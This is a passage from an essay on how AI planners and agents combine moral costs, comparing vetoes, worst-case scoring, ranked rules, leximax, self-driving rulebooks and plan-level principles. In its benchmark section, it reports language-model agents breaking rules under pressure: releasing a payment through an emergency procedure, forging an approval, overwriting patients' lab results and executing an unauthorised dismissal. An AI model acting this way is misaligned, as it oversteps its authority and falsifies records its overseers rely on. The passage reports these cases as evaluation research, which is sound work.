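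A defender of the veto can answer that an agent allowed to make exceptions may abuse that discretion. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence. It tested 12 openly available language models as agents in 97 office scenarios where an agent could not complete its task without breaking a rule, and so could comply only by stopping and reporting back. When the rule appeared in an internal document, the agents broke it in 32.2 per cent of runs. This rose to 43.6 per cent when the instructions also told them to see the task through and the software sent them back to work whenever they stopped. When the user stated the same rules directly, the agents broke them in 4.7 per cent of runs without this added pressure and 8.5 per cent with it.

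Few of these violations happened because the agent didn't know the rule. With the added pressure, 98.3 per cent of the violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen. In a sample of violations that occurred only under pressure, the agent most often broke the rule by using an emergency option after the normal procedure had failed. In one run, a research payment had only one of the two signatures it needed, and the agent, Gemma 4 12B, released the money through a procedure meant only for payments that a bank had returned. When the user stated the rule, the same model did not release the payment, even after six reminders.

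These results show that several current models make exceptions badly, which is a reason to make the gravest actions unavailable to them. They don't show that the taxi should keep to the speed limit. A moral-cost limit above zero can rule out a grave action, such as driving at a pedestrian, and still allow speeding, provided that it falls between the moral costs of the two.

### The smart home that would not evacuate

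Dennis and Fisher's smart home did not light the way out of a fire, because a negative value of 1 for the lights blocked a benefit of 10 for the residents' safety. The veto on actions did not cause this failure, though it appears to. The program applied the principle of double effect, which has five conditions. The table checks these conditions against the simplified model that Dennis and Fisher published, and treats any value they did not list as zero.

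| Condition | In the smart home | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The action itself has no negative value | Neither switching on the lights nor attempting an evacuation has one | passes |
| No intended consequence has a negative value | The lights being on is intended and has a value of −1 | fails |
| Some intended consequence has a positive value | The model lists people leaving as intended, with no value, but not their safety | fails |
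| No negative consequence is a means to a positive one | The lights being on (−1) is a means to safety (10) | fails |
| The values of the consequences add up to more than zero | 10 − 1 = 9 | passes |

Dennis and Fisher blame the fourth condition, the means-end condition. The program tests it by working out what would happen if the lights were off and everything else stayed the same. The residents could not see to leave and would not be safe, so the lights count as a cause of their safety. The other two failures may come from simplifying the model.

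The first condition is the deontological veto, and the evacuation passes it only because the designers attached the −1 to the lights being on, which is a consequence. If they had attached it to the action of switching the lights on, a veto at zero would have been enough to forbid the evacuation, even without the means-end condition. A limit of 1 would have permitted it. Worst-case aggregation without a limit would also have permitted it if the rule set had included a duty to rescue the residents, with a moral cost of 10 for leaving them in the fire, because 1 is less than 10.

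Under the means-end condition, as under the veto, the size of a negative value does not matter. The lights would have blocked the evacuation even if their value had been −0.01 or the value of safety had been 10,000. The condition adds a test of causal role, so the same −1 is acceptable as a side effect but not as a means. Dennis and Fisher can therefore satisfy it by moving the negative value to the consumption of resources, which does not help anyone to leave. The same move would not affect a negative value attached to the action itself.

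The case also qualifies the argument from explanation. After a refusal, the program can report that the lights were the reason. But Dennis and Fisher, who built the system, did not foresee the refusal, and they think many other people would have failed to foresee it too.

### Scoring language-model agents

Researchers who test language-model agents on long tasks face the same choice when they score a completed run. They can fail the run for any breach, which is a veto with a threshold of zero, or they can count or grade what went wrong. Several recent benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) do both, so readers can see how much the choice matters.

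Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SkillForgeBench*, give the two formulas side by side. Each of their 842 tasks has k checks, and rᵢ is 1 if the agent passes check i and 0 if it fails. Then

strict score = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ, and loose score = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ) / k.

The product is 1 only if every check is 1, so it always equals the lowest rᵢ. The strict score is therefore worst-case aggregation with a cost of 1 for every failure, and the loose score is additive aggregation divided by the number of checks. On the checks of the finished work, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, had a loose score of 85.7 per cent and a strict score of 40.9 per cent. On the checks of how it did the work, its loose score was 87.9 per cent and its strict score was 27.7 per cent.

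In *HANDBOOK.md*, Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) gave agents 65 office tasks governed by company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. Each task had about 13 checks on average, and a run passed only if it passed every check. In July 2026 the best model passed 36.2 per cent of runs. A second measure allowed one failed check.

The limit need not be zero. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) pressured agents to meet performance targets. In one scenario, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial when only 30 qualified, and one model overwrote the laboratory results of the other 25. A panel of language models graded each run from 0 to 5. A grade of 3 or above means intentional misconduct and counts as a failure. The researchers also report the average grade.

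In *ST-WebAgentBench*, Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024) tested three web-browsing agents built on GPT-4o, now an old model. They report the share of tasks each agent completed without any violation, as well as the number of violations. In each pair below, the two measures rank the agents in opposite orders.

| Source | Agent | Strict measure | Looser measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panavas and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 21.5% of runs pass | about 32% pass with one failure allowed |
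| | Claude Opus 4.8 (default) | 18.9% pass | about 41% pass |
| Li, Zhou and colleagues | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 18.4% of tasks pass every check on the finished work | 79.2% average score on those checks |
| | Kimi K2.6 | 20.1% | 78.1% |
| Li, Fung and colleagues | Llama-4-Maverick | 16.2% of runs fail | average grade 1.68 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 21.2% fail | average grade 0.71 |
| Levy and colleagues | AgentWorkflowMemory | 20% of tasks completed without a violation | 37 breaches of user consent |
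| | WorkArena Legacy | 15% | 4 breaches of user consent |

The gap between Gemini and Kimi is small on both measures, but the differences in severity are not small. Llama-4-Maverick averaged 1.68 overall, so even if all its failed runs had received the worst grade, its other runs must have averaged at least 1.0. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.5's other runs averaged at most about 0.1. Llama failed less often than GPT-5.5 but misbehaved mildly in many more runs, and a veto with its limit at 3 does not count those milder cases.

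The web agents differ for another reason. The strict measure gives every incomplete task a score of zero, so breaking a rule in a failed attempt doesn't lower the agent's score. AgentWorkflowMemory completed more tasks properly but asked for consent far less reliably. A company that wants finished work might choose it for its completion score and later regret its failures to ask for consent.

Panavas and colleagues defend strict scoring by arguing that the missed requirement is often an important control, such as an approval. One run deserved to fail because GPT-5.5 carried out a dismissal ordered by a vice-president when only two other named people could authorise it. But about 72 per cent of the checks concern work the agent should have produced, and under a veto at zero, a spreadsheet without a required column fails a run just as completely as an unauthorised dismissal.

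Strict scoring also leaves out what an agent does after its first serious breach. In one of Lee and colleagues' scenarios, a model submitted a regulatory return without the finance chief's signature and recorded an approval he had never given. The run counts as one violation, as it would have without the forgery, so the two cases tie, like plans B and C.

Strict scores also depend heavily on how many rules apply. In Levy and colleagues' tests, the share of tasks completed without a violation fell from 18.2 per cent with one active rule to 7.1 per cent with more than five, while the share completed with or without violations hardly changed. Taking the maximum does not penalise a plan for its length when the costs of its actions are known, but an agent that sometimes makes mistakes has more chances to fail when there are more checks.

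*GroundEval* (2026) uses a scheme between the two. It multiplies an agent's score by (1 − v)², where v is the rate of violations over the run's tool calls, which are the agent's requests to other software. At a rate of 0.1 the agent keeps 81 per cent of its score, and at 0.5 it keeps 25 per cent. A single violation in a long run therefore lowers the score only slightly, while persistent violations lower it heavily even if the agent's answers are correct. But because v is a rate, an agent can lower it by making extra harmless calls, just as the care robot could lower its average cost by walking up and down the corridor.

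## Ranking rules by gravity and counting within a rank

Addition lets enough small breaches outweigh a grave one, and worst-case aggregation ignores every breach except the worst. Rank-first comparison avoids both problems. The designer sorts the rules into ranks by gravity, and the program compares plans on the gravest rank first. It looks at the next rank only if the plans have the same number of breaches at the first. If nₖ is the number of breaches at rank k, and m is the gravest rank, each plan has a list

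(nₘ, …, n₂, n₁).

The program compares two plans' lists from left to right and ranks higher the plan with the smaller number at the first place where the lists differ. With taking at rank 2 and deception at rank 1, the care robot's lists are (0, 3) for plan A, (1, 0) for plan B and (1, 1) for plan C, so the order from best to worst is A, B, C.

A planner can still work backwards from the goal, as it does under addition, but it adds up lists instead of single costs. An unnecessary deception always makes the list worse, so the robot has a reason to avoid it even if it must also take the card.

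### An aircraft that has to land

*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) describes Ethan, a system that uses a ranking to choose between plans for an uncrewed aircraft. The same four researchers described an earlier version in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013). Ethan normally follows plans that already comply with the rules of the air. If those plans fail or run out, an outside planner proposes new ones and labels each with the ethical principles it would break, and Ethan picks the least unethical plan.

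Dennis, in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, a set of slides, summarises how the 2016 system compares two plans:

1. A plan that breaks no principle is better than a plan that breaks one.
2. If both plans break principles, the program sets aside the principles they have in common and finds the worst one left on each side. The plan with the graver one is worse.
3. If those are equally grave, the plan that breaks more principles is worse.

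Dennis and Fisher describe an emergency landing with four principles, from most to least grave: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage the aircraft, and do not damage property. Landing in an empty field breaks none of them. Landing on an empty public road or in a field with overhead power lines puts property at risk, and landing in a field with people in it puts people at risk. The aircraft should therefore choose the empty field if there is one, then either the road or the field with power lines, and the field with people last.

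The 2013 version has no empty field, but its more detailed principles distinguish the road from the power lines. Rank 5 is the gravest.

| Landing site | Principles at risk, with their ranks | Ranks added up |
|---|---|---|
| Empty public road | critical infrastructure (4), minimum height (2) | 6 |
| Field with power lines | critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), minimum height (2), own aircraft (1) | 10 |
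| Field with people | people (5), minimum height (2) | 7 |

The road and the power lines share the principles at ranks 4 and 2. Once those are set aside, no principle counts against the road, so it is the better choice. It is also better than the field with people, because the principle about infrastructure (rank 4) is less grave than the one about people (rank 5). The last column is not part of the system. It shows what would happen if a programmer mistook the ranks for quantities and added them. The road would still come first, but if it were blocked, the aircraft would land among the people (total 7) instead of on the power lines (total 10).

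The researchers verified the program by model checking, which explores every possible run of a system model and tests whether a stated property holds in all of them. For the landing, they varied which sites were available and confirmed that the aircraft would land on the road only when there was no empty field. Dennis lists two further checks, one using unnamed plans with every combination of broken principles and the other using fixed plans that might succeed or fail. In both, the aircraft always made the least unethical choice.

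These results show that the program follows its ranking, but not that the ranking is right or that the outside planner has labelled the plans correctly. The 2016 paper says only that the agent chooses the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs".

Dennis and colleagues verified that whenever the chosen plan breaks a principle, every untried plan breaks one that is at least as grave. This does not guarantee that the program picks the best plan. In one 2013 scenario, an intruder aircraft flies straight at the uncrewed one and matches its turns, leaving two plans. Returning to base risks a collision with another aircraft, and an emergency landing risks the same collision and breaks two lesser principles as well. A faulty program that chose the emergency landing would still pass the check, because the gravest violation is the same in both plans. Dennis and colleagues note that verifying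 further properties of this kind could establish that the program always picks the best plan.

### Repeated breaches and leximax

The 2013 ordering compares the sets of principles that two plans break, so breaking the same principle again doesn't affect the comparison. In Dennis's summary, the 2016 ordering also counts the principles broken rather than the individual breaches. For the care robot, this still gives the order A, B, C. But plan A would tie with a plan that involved a single deception, and after the first lie the robot would have no reason to avoid telling more.

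Comparing sets also complicates planning. A lie doesn't make a plan any worse if the robot has already told one, so the state has to include every principle the robot has broken so far.

A method called leximax counts repetitions without needing separate ranks. It sorts each plan's costs from largest to smallest, compares the largest, and moves to the next-largest on a tie. With zeros to fill the gaps, the care robot's plans look like this:

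- Plan A: 2, 2, 2
- Plan B: 5, 0, 0
- Plan C: 5, 2, 0

Plan A is better than the others at the first position, and B is better than C at the second. Any extra breach makes the sorted list worse somewhere, so leximax fixes the main fault of the plain maximum. Like the maximum, it uses only the order of the costs.

If every distinct cost has its own rank, leximax and counting within ranks always give the same verdict, because sorting puts all the gravest breaches first. Their verdicts can differ when a rank contains rules with different costs. Under leximax, a thousand actions that cost 4.9 each are better than one that costs 5. If a designer puts both costs in one rank and adds them up, the totals are 4,900 and 5, so the single action is better.

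If the designer splits the cost of taking the card evenly across three actions, leximax ranks plan B above plan A, as the plain maximum does. When the program counts breaches by rank instead, each of the three actions is still a taking, so plan A ranks higher.

### Ranked values in temporal logic

Some moral requirements concern the order of events and not just single actions. In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) write an agent's values as formulas in linear temporal logic, the same family of languages used for the cleaning robot's norms. One of their examples is closing an outside door immediately after opening it in cold weather. They rank the values in sets Ω₁, Ω₂, …, Ωₘ, with the most important in Ω₁. A plan either satisfies a value or does not.

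They define two ways to compare plans within a set. The qualitative ordering prefers a plan that satisfies every value the other satisfies and at least one more. The quantitative ordering prefers the plan that satisfies more values. In both, the program compares plans on a lower set only if they tie on every higher set.

The difference matters when each plan satisfies a value that the other breaks. Suppose one set contains both "do not kill humans" and "do not leave the door open", and the agent can satisfy only one of them. The qualitative ordering cannot compare the two plans, and the quantitative ordering treats them as equal. Grandi and colleagues use this case to argue for ranking values, so that those such as closing doors only break ties.

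Their main example is a robot that delivers blood in a hospital and finds a person in its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air horn, which annoys people and is dangerous near the operating theatre. Its first value is never to do anything dangerous, and its second is never to annoy anyone. It also has the goals of reaching its destination and of doing so without delay. A setting that Grandi and colleagues call the degree of morality determines where these goals go in the ranking:

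| Place of the goals | Far from the theatre | Near the theatre |
|---|---|---|
| Below both values | asks | asks |
| Between the two values | sounds the horn | asks |

An urgent delivery can therefore justify annoying someone but not endangering a patient. Grandi and colleagues would not let this robot's goals rise above the first value.

The ranking makes explanations short, because the choice between two plans always depends on a single value or set of values. However, if a value can only be satisfied or broken, repeated violations count the same as one, so a plan with three lies is no worse under "Never deceive anyone" than a plan with one. The designer could write a separate value for each person and use the quantitative ordering, but would have to know in advance whom the robot might meet. Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that their system is less suited to values that a plan can satisfy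 to different degrees.

### Turning ranks into costs

*Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) proposes an extension to PDDL, a standard language for describing planning problems, that lets users mark goals as strong (compulsory) or soft. *Generating preferred plans with ethical features* (Jedwabny, Bisquert and Croitoru) translates ethical rules into soft goals. These rules state preferences among morally relevant features of a plan and can express several ethical theories.

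*Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) describes a prototype that uses a translation method from Jedwabny's doctoral thesis. A language model proposes ethical rules for a planning problem. The user corrects them and gives each ethical feature, such as dishonesty, a significance level from 1 to 5. The program then converts the rules into action costs for an ordinary planner. But a planner that minimises total cost treats the five levels as strict ranks only if their costs are far enough apart. Otherwise, enough features at level 1 can outweigh one at level 5.

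How far apart they must be depends on how often a plan can break rules at each rank. Number the ranks from 0 for the least grave, and suppose no plan has more than L breaches at any rank. Give each breach at rank k the weight (L + 1)ᵏ. The most that all the ranks below k can contribute is

L × [1 + (L + 1) + (L + 1)² + … + (L + 1)ᵏ⁻¹] = (L + 1)ᵏ − 1.

The largest possible total weight of breaches below rank k is 1 less than the weight of a single breach at rank k, so no combination of lesser breaches can outweigh it. The counts work like digits in base L + 1, where a larger digit outweighs any difference in the digits to its right. If the lowest weight is 1, these are the smallest whole-number weights that guarantee the ranking.

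In the care robot example, no rank has more than three breaches, so L = 3 and the weights are 1 for deception and 4 for taking. Plans A, B and C then total 3, 4 and 5, which matches their order under the ranking. If the designer had assumed at most two breaches per rank, the weights would be 1 and 3, and plans A and B would tie at 3. By the same test, Kasenberg and Scheutz's weights of 1, 5, 200 and 40,000 match a ranking, without discounting, only while the cleaning robot breaks each norm at most four times, because five steps with a dirty room weigh as much as one interruption.

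The weights grow quickly. With L = 100 and ten ranks, k runs from 0 to 9, and the top weight is 101⁹, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁸. Double-precision floating-point numbers represent every whole number only up to 2⁵³, or about 9 × 10¹⁵. Near the top weight, neighbouring floating-point numbers are 128 apart. If a plan already has one breach at the top rank and the program adds a hundred breaches at the lowest rank one at a time, rounding leaves the total unchanged. With L = 100, at most seven ranks fit within the exact range.

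A program can avoid the problem by storing the counts as a list and comparing them directly. Weights also fail if there is no limit on the number of breaches, or if rules have graded scores that can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. If each uncomfortable jolt has a weight of 1, speeding would need a weight of more than 100,000 per second for an extra thousandth of a second above the speed limit to outweigh a hundred jolts. A smaller difference would need a larger weight.

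### Rulebooks for self-driving cars

Censi and colleagues developed rulebooks for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, a rule is a function that gives a whole course of events a violation score of zero or more. A speed-limit rule might measure the time spent above 45 km/h, and a rule against hurting people might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Because the scores measure how large a violation is, the car can limit a violation it cannot avoid.

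One course of events x is at least as good as another, y, if this condition holds for every rule r:

if r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

In words, x may do worse on a rule only if it does better on a graver one. When all the rules are ranked in a single order, this is ordinary rank-first comparison. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) points out that a weighted sum is also a special case, in which all the rules have equal rank.

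A designer can also leave two rules unranked. If a stationary vehicle blocks part of the lane, a car can stay in its lane and pass too close, or keep its distance and cross the lane boundary. Without a ranking between lane keeping and clearance, the rulebook does not determine which is better, so developers add priorities until it does. In nuTonomy's experiments, the planned path crossed the boundary when clearance ranked higher and stayed in the lane when lane keeping ranked higher.

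A designer can merge two rules of equal rank in a rulebook into one score, provided the merged score rises whenever one of the original scores rises and the other stays the same. A sum with positive weights meets this condition, but the maximum does not, because raising the smaller score can leave it unchanged.

In another experiment, the researchers made the planner act as if two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one driving the wrong way in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could slow by at most 3.5 metres per second each second, so it needed about 12.9 metres to stop, more than the gap even if the vehicles had been stationary. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to brake and so reduced the speed of impact. When collisions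 that were the car's own fault ranked higher, it stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle. This avoided an at-fault collision but made the impact faster, and under a strict ranking the planner would have made the same choice however large the difference in speed.

Censi and colleagues think the most important priorities should be settled by national or international regulations after public debate, not by engineers. Their own production rulebooks had about 15 rules in 2019. They estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, in roughly a dozen ranked groups.

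### Firm limits with weighing underneath

A simpler mixed scheme has only two levels. A few firm rules exclude some options altogether, and the program weighs everything else. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, express it as

maximise V(π) subject to ρ(π),

where π is a policy, which specifies an action for every state, V is its value for the task, and ρ is a moral principle that each policy either satisfies or fails. One of their principles, based on the golden rule, forbids an action that lowers another agent's expected value by more than a set tolerance. They tested several tolerances on cars merging into a lane and measured the price of morality, the task value that an agent gives up in order to comply.

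The designer has to decide which rules are firm limits, and the same rule can be modelled as a limit or as a cost. Jones and Wray (2024), in *Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning*, simulated a robot that patrols a warehouse and should not enter a square where a person is standing. They first treated this rule as a cost added to the cost of movement. In a layout with an easy detour, the robot avoided people if the added cost was above 4. In a layout with a long detour, the added cost had to be above 8. A robot with an added cost of 6 would avoid people in the first layout but not in the second. If the rule is a firm limit, the planner never considers occupied squares, however long the detour. Jones and Wray think a cost suits a courtesy like this one, since a robot should not have to follow it in every case.

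Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models has a similar structure. The models are meant to follow a few firm rules in especially high-stakes cases and otherwise to weigh their aims, generally putting safety first.

Firm limits and rankings lead to different results when every option breaks the gravest rule. If plan A is unavailable, a firm rule against taking property rules out both B and C, while a ranking selects B. Rulebooks never forbid an outcome completely, because a car about to crash must still take the least bad option. A firm limit is safer for a system that can stop and ask for help, as long as stopping does no serious harm.

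### How often the lesser rules decide

Critics object that in a strict ranking, the lesser rules almost never affect the choice between plans. Whether this is true depends on how often plans tie on the graver rules. Suppose there are ten ranks, and two plans have the same chance of tying at each one, independently of the others. If that chance is 50 per cent, the comparison reaches the last rank about one time in 500. If it is 90 per cent, the comparison gets there 39 per cent of the time.

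Ties should be common when the program counts grave breaches, because most plans contain none. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, expect most everyday decisions to involve at most one ethical consideration. The objection is much stronger for graded scores. If two routes both exceed the speed limit, they will hardly ever exceed it for exactly the same length of time, so a difference of a hundredth of a second would override every rule about comfort.

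One remedy is to use a few broad ranks and add up costs within each. The designer could put taking and deception in the same rank and reserve a higher one for injuries. Plan B would then beat plan A, with a cost of 5 against 6, as it does under the plain sum, but no number of avoided deceptions could justify hurting someone. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving cars, sets priorities between groups of rules in this way and lets them change with the situation. For an ambulance on duty, making progress may rank above the rules of the road, so the ambulance may drive against traffic. An algorithm can also reorder the groups to fit people's judgements of sample drives as closely as possible.

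Sorting rules into broad ranks saves little of the work of setting weights. A single sum over 200 rules needs 199 ratios between weights, while sorting the rules into 12 ranks and adding within each still needs 188. Ranking does prevent a mistake in one of those ratios from making a comfort rule outweigh a safety rule, but the designer must still defend the boundaries between ranks.

Another remedy is to ignore small differences on the graver rule, but this can leave the program without a best plan. Suppose the car treats two routes as tied if their times above the speed limit differ by one second or less, and then prefers the one with less hard braking.

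| Route | Seconds above the limit | Hard brakings |
|---|---|---|
| X | 4.0 | 3 |
| Y | 4.8 | 2 |
| Z | 5.6 | 1 |

Y beats X because they tie on speeding and Y has fewer hard brakings. Z beats Y for the same reason. But X beats Z because a 1.6-second difference in speeding is too large to ignore, so each route is worse than one of the others.

Fixed bands prevent such circles. If all times from 4 up to 5 seconds count as equal, and so do all times from 5 up to 6, then X and Y tie on speeding, Z is worse than both, and Y wins. The drawback is that trivially different times on either side of a boundary, such as 4.99 and 5.01 seconds, fall into different bands.

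## Judging the plan as a whole

The sum, the maximum and the ranking of rules all start with a program checking each action separately for breaches. Lindner and colleagues argue that a program should not start this way, because a step that looks bad on its own may be necessary to reach a much better final state.

A step can also look better than the plan it belongs to. In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) simulate a rescue vehicle ordered to fetch a victim, John, before a deadline. On the way it passes near a second victim, Sheila. Their "utilitarian" agent scores a state by adding 100 points for each person rescued and 50 for each person on board. It then subtracts 100 for each death and a further amount for time and hazards. The agent compares its present score with the score just after picking Sheila up. The pickup adds 50 points immediately, while the 100-point deduction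 for John's death comes only later, so the vehicle detours to pick Sheila up and reaches John too late.

Two breaches can interact as well. Suppose that in plan C the robot takes the key card the nurse needs to get back into the ward, and deceives a porter who would otherwise have let her in. She is locked out only because the robot did both things. The costs of 5 and 2 cover taking the card and deceiving the porter, but not the lockout.

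Costs that depend on the state can deal with part of this problem, because they let an earlier action affect the cost of a later one. For example, deceiving the porter can have a higher cost once the robot has the card. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) gives an example in which a program must not delete files that have no backup on tape, but may delete a file after copying it to tape. It is harder to handle a later event that changes the significance of an earlier action, as when the robot returns the card, because the program has already counted the earlier action's cost.

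### Principles for whole plans

Lindner and colleagues define the value of a state as the sum of the values of its facts. In both of their trolley models, the five people count for 5 if they live and −5 if they die, and the one person counts for 1 or −1. The final state is therefore worth 5 − 1 = 4 if the bystander acts and 1 − 5 = −4 otherwise. These totals exclude the −1 that they assign to the act of pushing, because it is the value of an action. The state is worth 6 before the trolley hits anyone, but they leave such states out of the comparison because the trolley will move whatever the bystander does.

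They define five principles for plans in addition to the deontological veto.

**Utilitarian.** A plan is permissible only if no reachable state has a higher value than its final state.

Under the **do-no-harm** principle, a plan is impermissible if its final state contains a bad fact that would have been absent had the agent left out one or more of the plan's actions. The program replaces the omitted actions with empty ones and skips any later action that this makes impossible.

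The **Asimovian** principle is named after Isaac Asimov, whose first law of robotics forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. Under this principle, a plan is impermissible if its final state contains a bad fact that some alternative plan would have avoided, even if that alternative causes some other harm.

**No harm as a means.** Under this rule, harm is acceptable as a side effect but not as a means to the goal. To test whether a harm is a means, the program deletes the effect that produces it and runs the plan again. If the plan no longer achieves the goal, the harm was a means. When the trolley is diverted, the five would still live if it didn't kill the one man, so his death is a side effect. In the footbridge case, the trolley would kill the five if the man didn't end up on the track, so the harm to him is a means.

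**Double effect** is the five-part test that blocked the smart home's evacuation, applied to a whole plan. It includes the deontological veto and the ban on harm as a means. It also requires the final state to have a value above zero, though that state need not be the best available.

Applied to the trolley models, these definitions give the following verdicts:

| Principle | Doing nothing | Pulling the lever | Pushing the man |
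|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | forbidden | permitted | permitted |
| Do-no-harm | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |
| Asimovian | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| No harm as a means | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| Double effect | forbidden | permitted | forbidden |

Pulling and pushing get different verdicts under the last two principles even though they lead to final states of equal value, so these verdicts depend on how the plan reaches its result. The do-no-harm principle can even give different verdicts on two plans with the same final state. If some harm exists at the start, a robot that removes it and then brings it back reaches the same final state as if it had done nothing. Doing nothing is permissible, but removing and restoring the harm is not, because the robot could have left out the last action.

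### Why the tests need subsets

Lindner and colleagues use a lighting example to explain why a program cannot test effects one at a time. Suppose a plan to make an object visible includes switching on an electric light and lighting a candle. If the program deletes the illumination from only one action, the object stays visible because the other action still lights the room. The program has to delete it from both to show that the object's visibility depends on the room being lit.

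Deleting every occurrence of an effect is also an unreliable test. Suppose a plan presses a toggle switch twice. Each press reverses the light, so the light ends in its original state. Deleting both presses gives the same result, but deleting only one leaves the light in the other state. The program therefore has to try deleting different subsets of the occurrences.

The do-no-harm principle must also be tested on subsets of actions, for the same reason. Suppose a robot leaves a refrigerator door open and also unplugs the refrigerator, and either mistake alone would spoil the insulin inside. A test of single actions would find no avoidable harm, because the insulin would still spoil if the robot left out only one of them. Testing subsets shows that leaving out both would have saved the insulin, so the plan violates the principle. A plan of ten actions has 1,023 non-empty subsets, so checking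 them all requires a lot of computation.

Krarup and colleagues use a test that takes less computation. Under it, a plan causes a harm if the harm is present at the end and is a direct effect of some action in the plan. This test can count a harm as caused by the plan even if it would have happened anyway, and it misses harm that comes about through an outside event. In Lindner and colleagues' model, pulling the lever only moves the lever, and the man is killed by an outside event, the trolley's movement, so the test would not count his death as caused by the plan. Krarup and colleagues avoid this problem in their trolley model by making the death a direct effect of pulling the lever.

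### Obligations as sets of trajectories

These principles judge a complete plan, but a robot already at work has to choose its next step. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, connects the two by identifying an obligation with a set of action trajectories, the sequences of actions that would fulfil it. Let T₁(φ, s) be the set of first actions of all the trajectories that fulfil obligation φ from state s. An action conforms to φ if it belongs to this set. Two obligations φ and ψ conflict in state s if no action conforms to both:

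T₁(φ, s) ∩ T₁(ψ, s) = ∅.

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) had already linked obligations to trajectories in a similar way.

Dargasz's example is a delivery robot that must cross a narrow bridge. It must not push anyone off the bridge, and it must rescue anyone who has fallen into the water. The first obligation is a constraint that many trajectories satisfy. A filter called a shield removes the unsafe actions, and the robot chooses whichever remaining action is best for its delivery. If moving down would knock someone into the water, the robot can still move left, right or up, pull someone out, or stay where it is.

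The second obligation is a moral goal, which the robot should achieve as well as it can. A neural network trained to carry out rescues picks one action in each state, and only that action conforms to the obligation. If the network picks "down" while someone is standing in the way, the two obligations conflict. The robot then follows a priority it has learned from feedback, or chooses at random if it has not learned one.

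Restricting moral goals to one action prevents a kind of procrastination. Standing still for a moment may be the first step of a trajectory that ends in rescuing a drowning person. If that were enough to conform to the goal, an agent could conform by standing still at each step until the person drowned.

Checking only the first action can still miss a later conflict. Neufeld's self-driving car entered a one-way street that it could leave only by trespassing or by reversing illegally. When the program checks the two obligations separately, entering the street conforms to both, because one trajectory avoids trespassing and another avoids illegal reversing. However, no trajectory through the street avoids both. The designer could catch the problem by combining the two obligations into one, but would have to foresee which obligations need combining.

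The "dutiful" agent in Muñoz-Avila and colleagues' simulation similarly checks before any detour whether it could still rescue John afterwards. It refuses the detour to Sheila, fetches John, and then picks up a third victim, Max. Another agent, which avoids hazards but does not make this check, takes a safer route to Sheila and still loses John.

### From final states to sums and back

Judging a plan by its final state and adding up the costs of its actions can produce the same ranking. Suppose that every breach creates a new fact, that no later action can remove this fact, and that its value is minus the moral cost of the breach. If K is the total value of all the other facts in the final state, then

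u(sₙ) = K − [c(s₀, a₁) + … + c(sₙ₋₁, aₙ)] = K − C(π).

When K is the same for every plan, the plan with the best final state is the one with the lowest total cost.

The modeller has to add these records, because an ordinary description of the world does not contain them. Repeated breaches need separate records. If the model has only the fact "the robot has deceived someone", the second and third deceptions leave it unchanged. With K set to zero, the care robot's plans have these values:

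| Records in the model | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for each rule broken | −2 | −5 | −7 | A, then B, then C |
| One for each breach | −6 | −5 | −7 | B, then A, then C |

Only the second row matches the sum. One record for each person deceived would be enough for plan A, but it would miss a second lie to the same person. A counter that rises by one with each deception works in both cases, with a count of k having the value −2k. Lindner and colleagues' notation allows this, since its variables can take many values and an action's effects can depend on the circumstances. The modeller must also avoid counting a wrong twice. If the record of taking the nurse's card has the value −5, the fact that she no longer has it should not carry a further penalty for the same wrong.

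The utilitarian principle may still reject the plan that ranks first, because it compares a plan with every reachable state, including those in which the robot has done nothing and has no breaches on record. When K is zero, doing nothing is worth 0 and all three plans are impermissible. Plan B becomes permissible only if delivering the medicine is worth at least 5.

Keyder and Geffner translate in the other direction, from final-state values to action costs. They add an "end" action that closes the original plan. For each desirable fact, the extended plan must then include one of two actions. "Collect" has zero cost and requires the fact to be true, while "forgo" requires the fact to be false and has a cost equal to the fact's value. The cost of the extended plan equals a constant minus the utility of the original plan, so the ranking stays the same.

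The method extends to negative values and to combinations of facts, such as a penalty of 10 when two facts both hold. A penalty of 10 for the lockout would raise the cost of plan C from 7 to 17 without changing the separate costs of taking and deceiving. An additive formula can therefore represent interactions between actions if it includes a penalty at the end. But that penalty depends on the combination, which supports the original objection that separate costs for the actions were not enough.

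The other principles need more work. Once the designer knows which harms at least one plan could avoid, the Asimovian principle rules out any plan that ends with one of those harms. Do-no-harm is more demanding because it can permit one plan and forbid another that ends in the same state. The program would have to track the states that every shortened version of the plan would have reached. *Moral Planning* (Benninger 2018), a student project supervised by Lindner and Mattmüller, describes a search algorithm that does this. A moral cost could be added at the end of the plan based on those states, but this would have little in common with giving each action a fixed cost.

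### Harm that is later repaired

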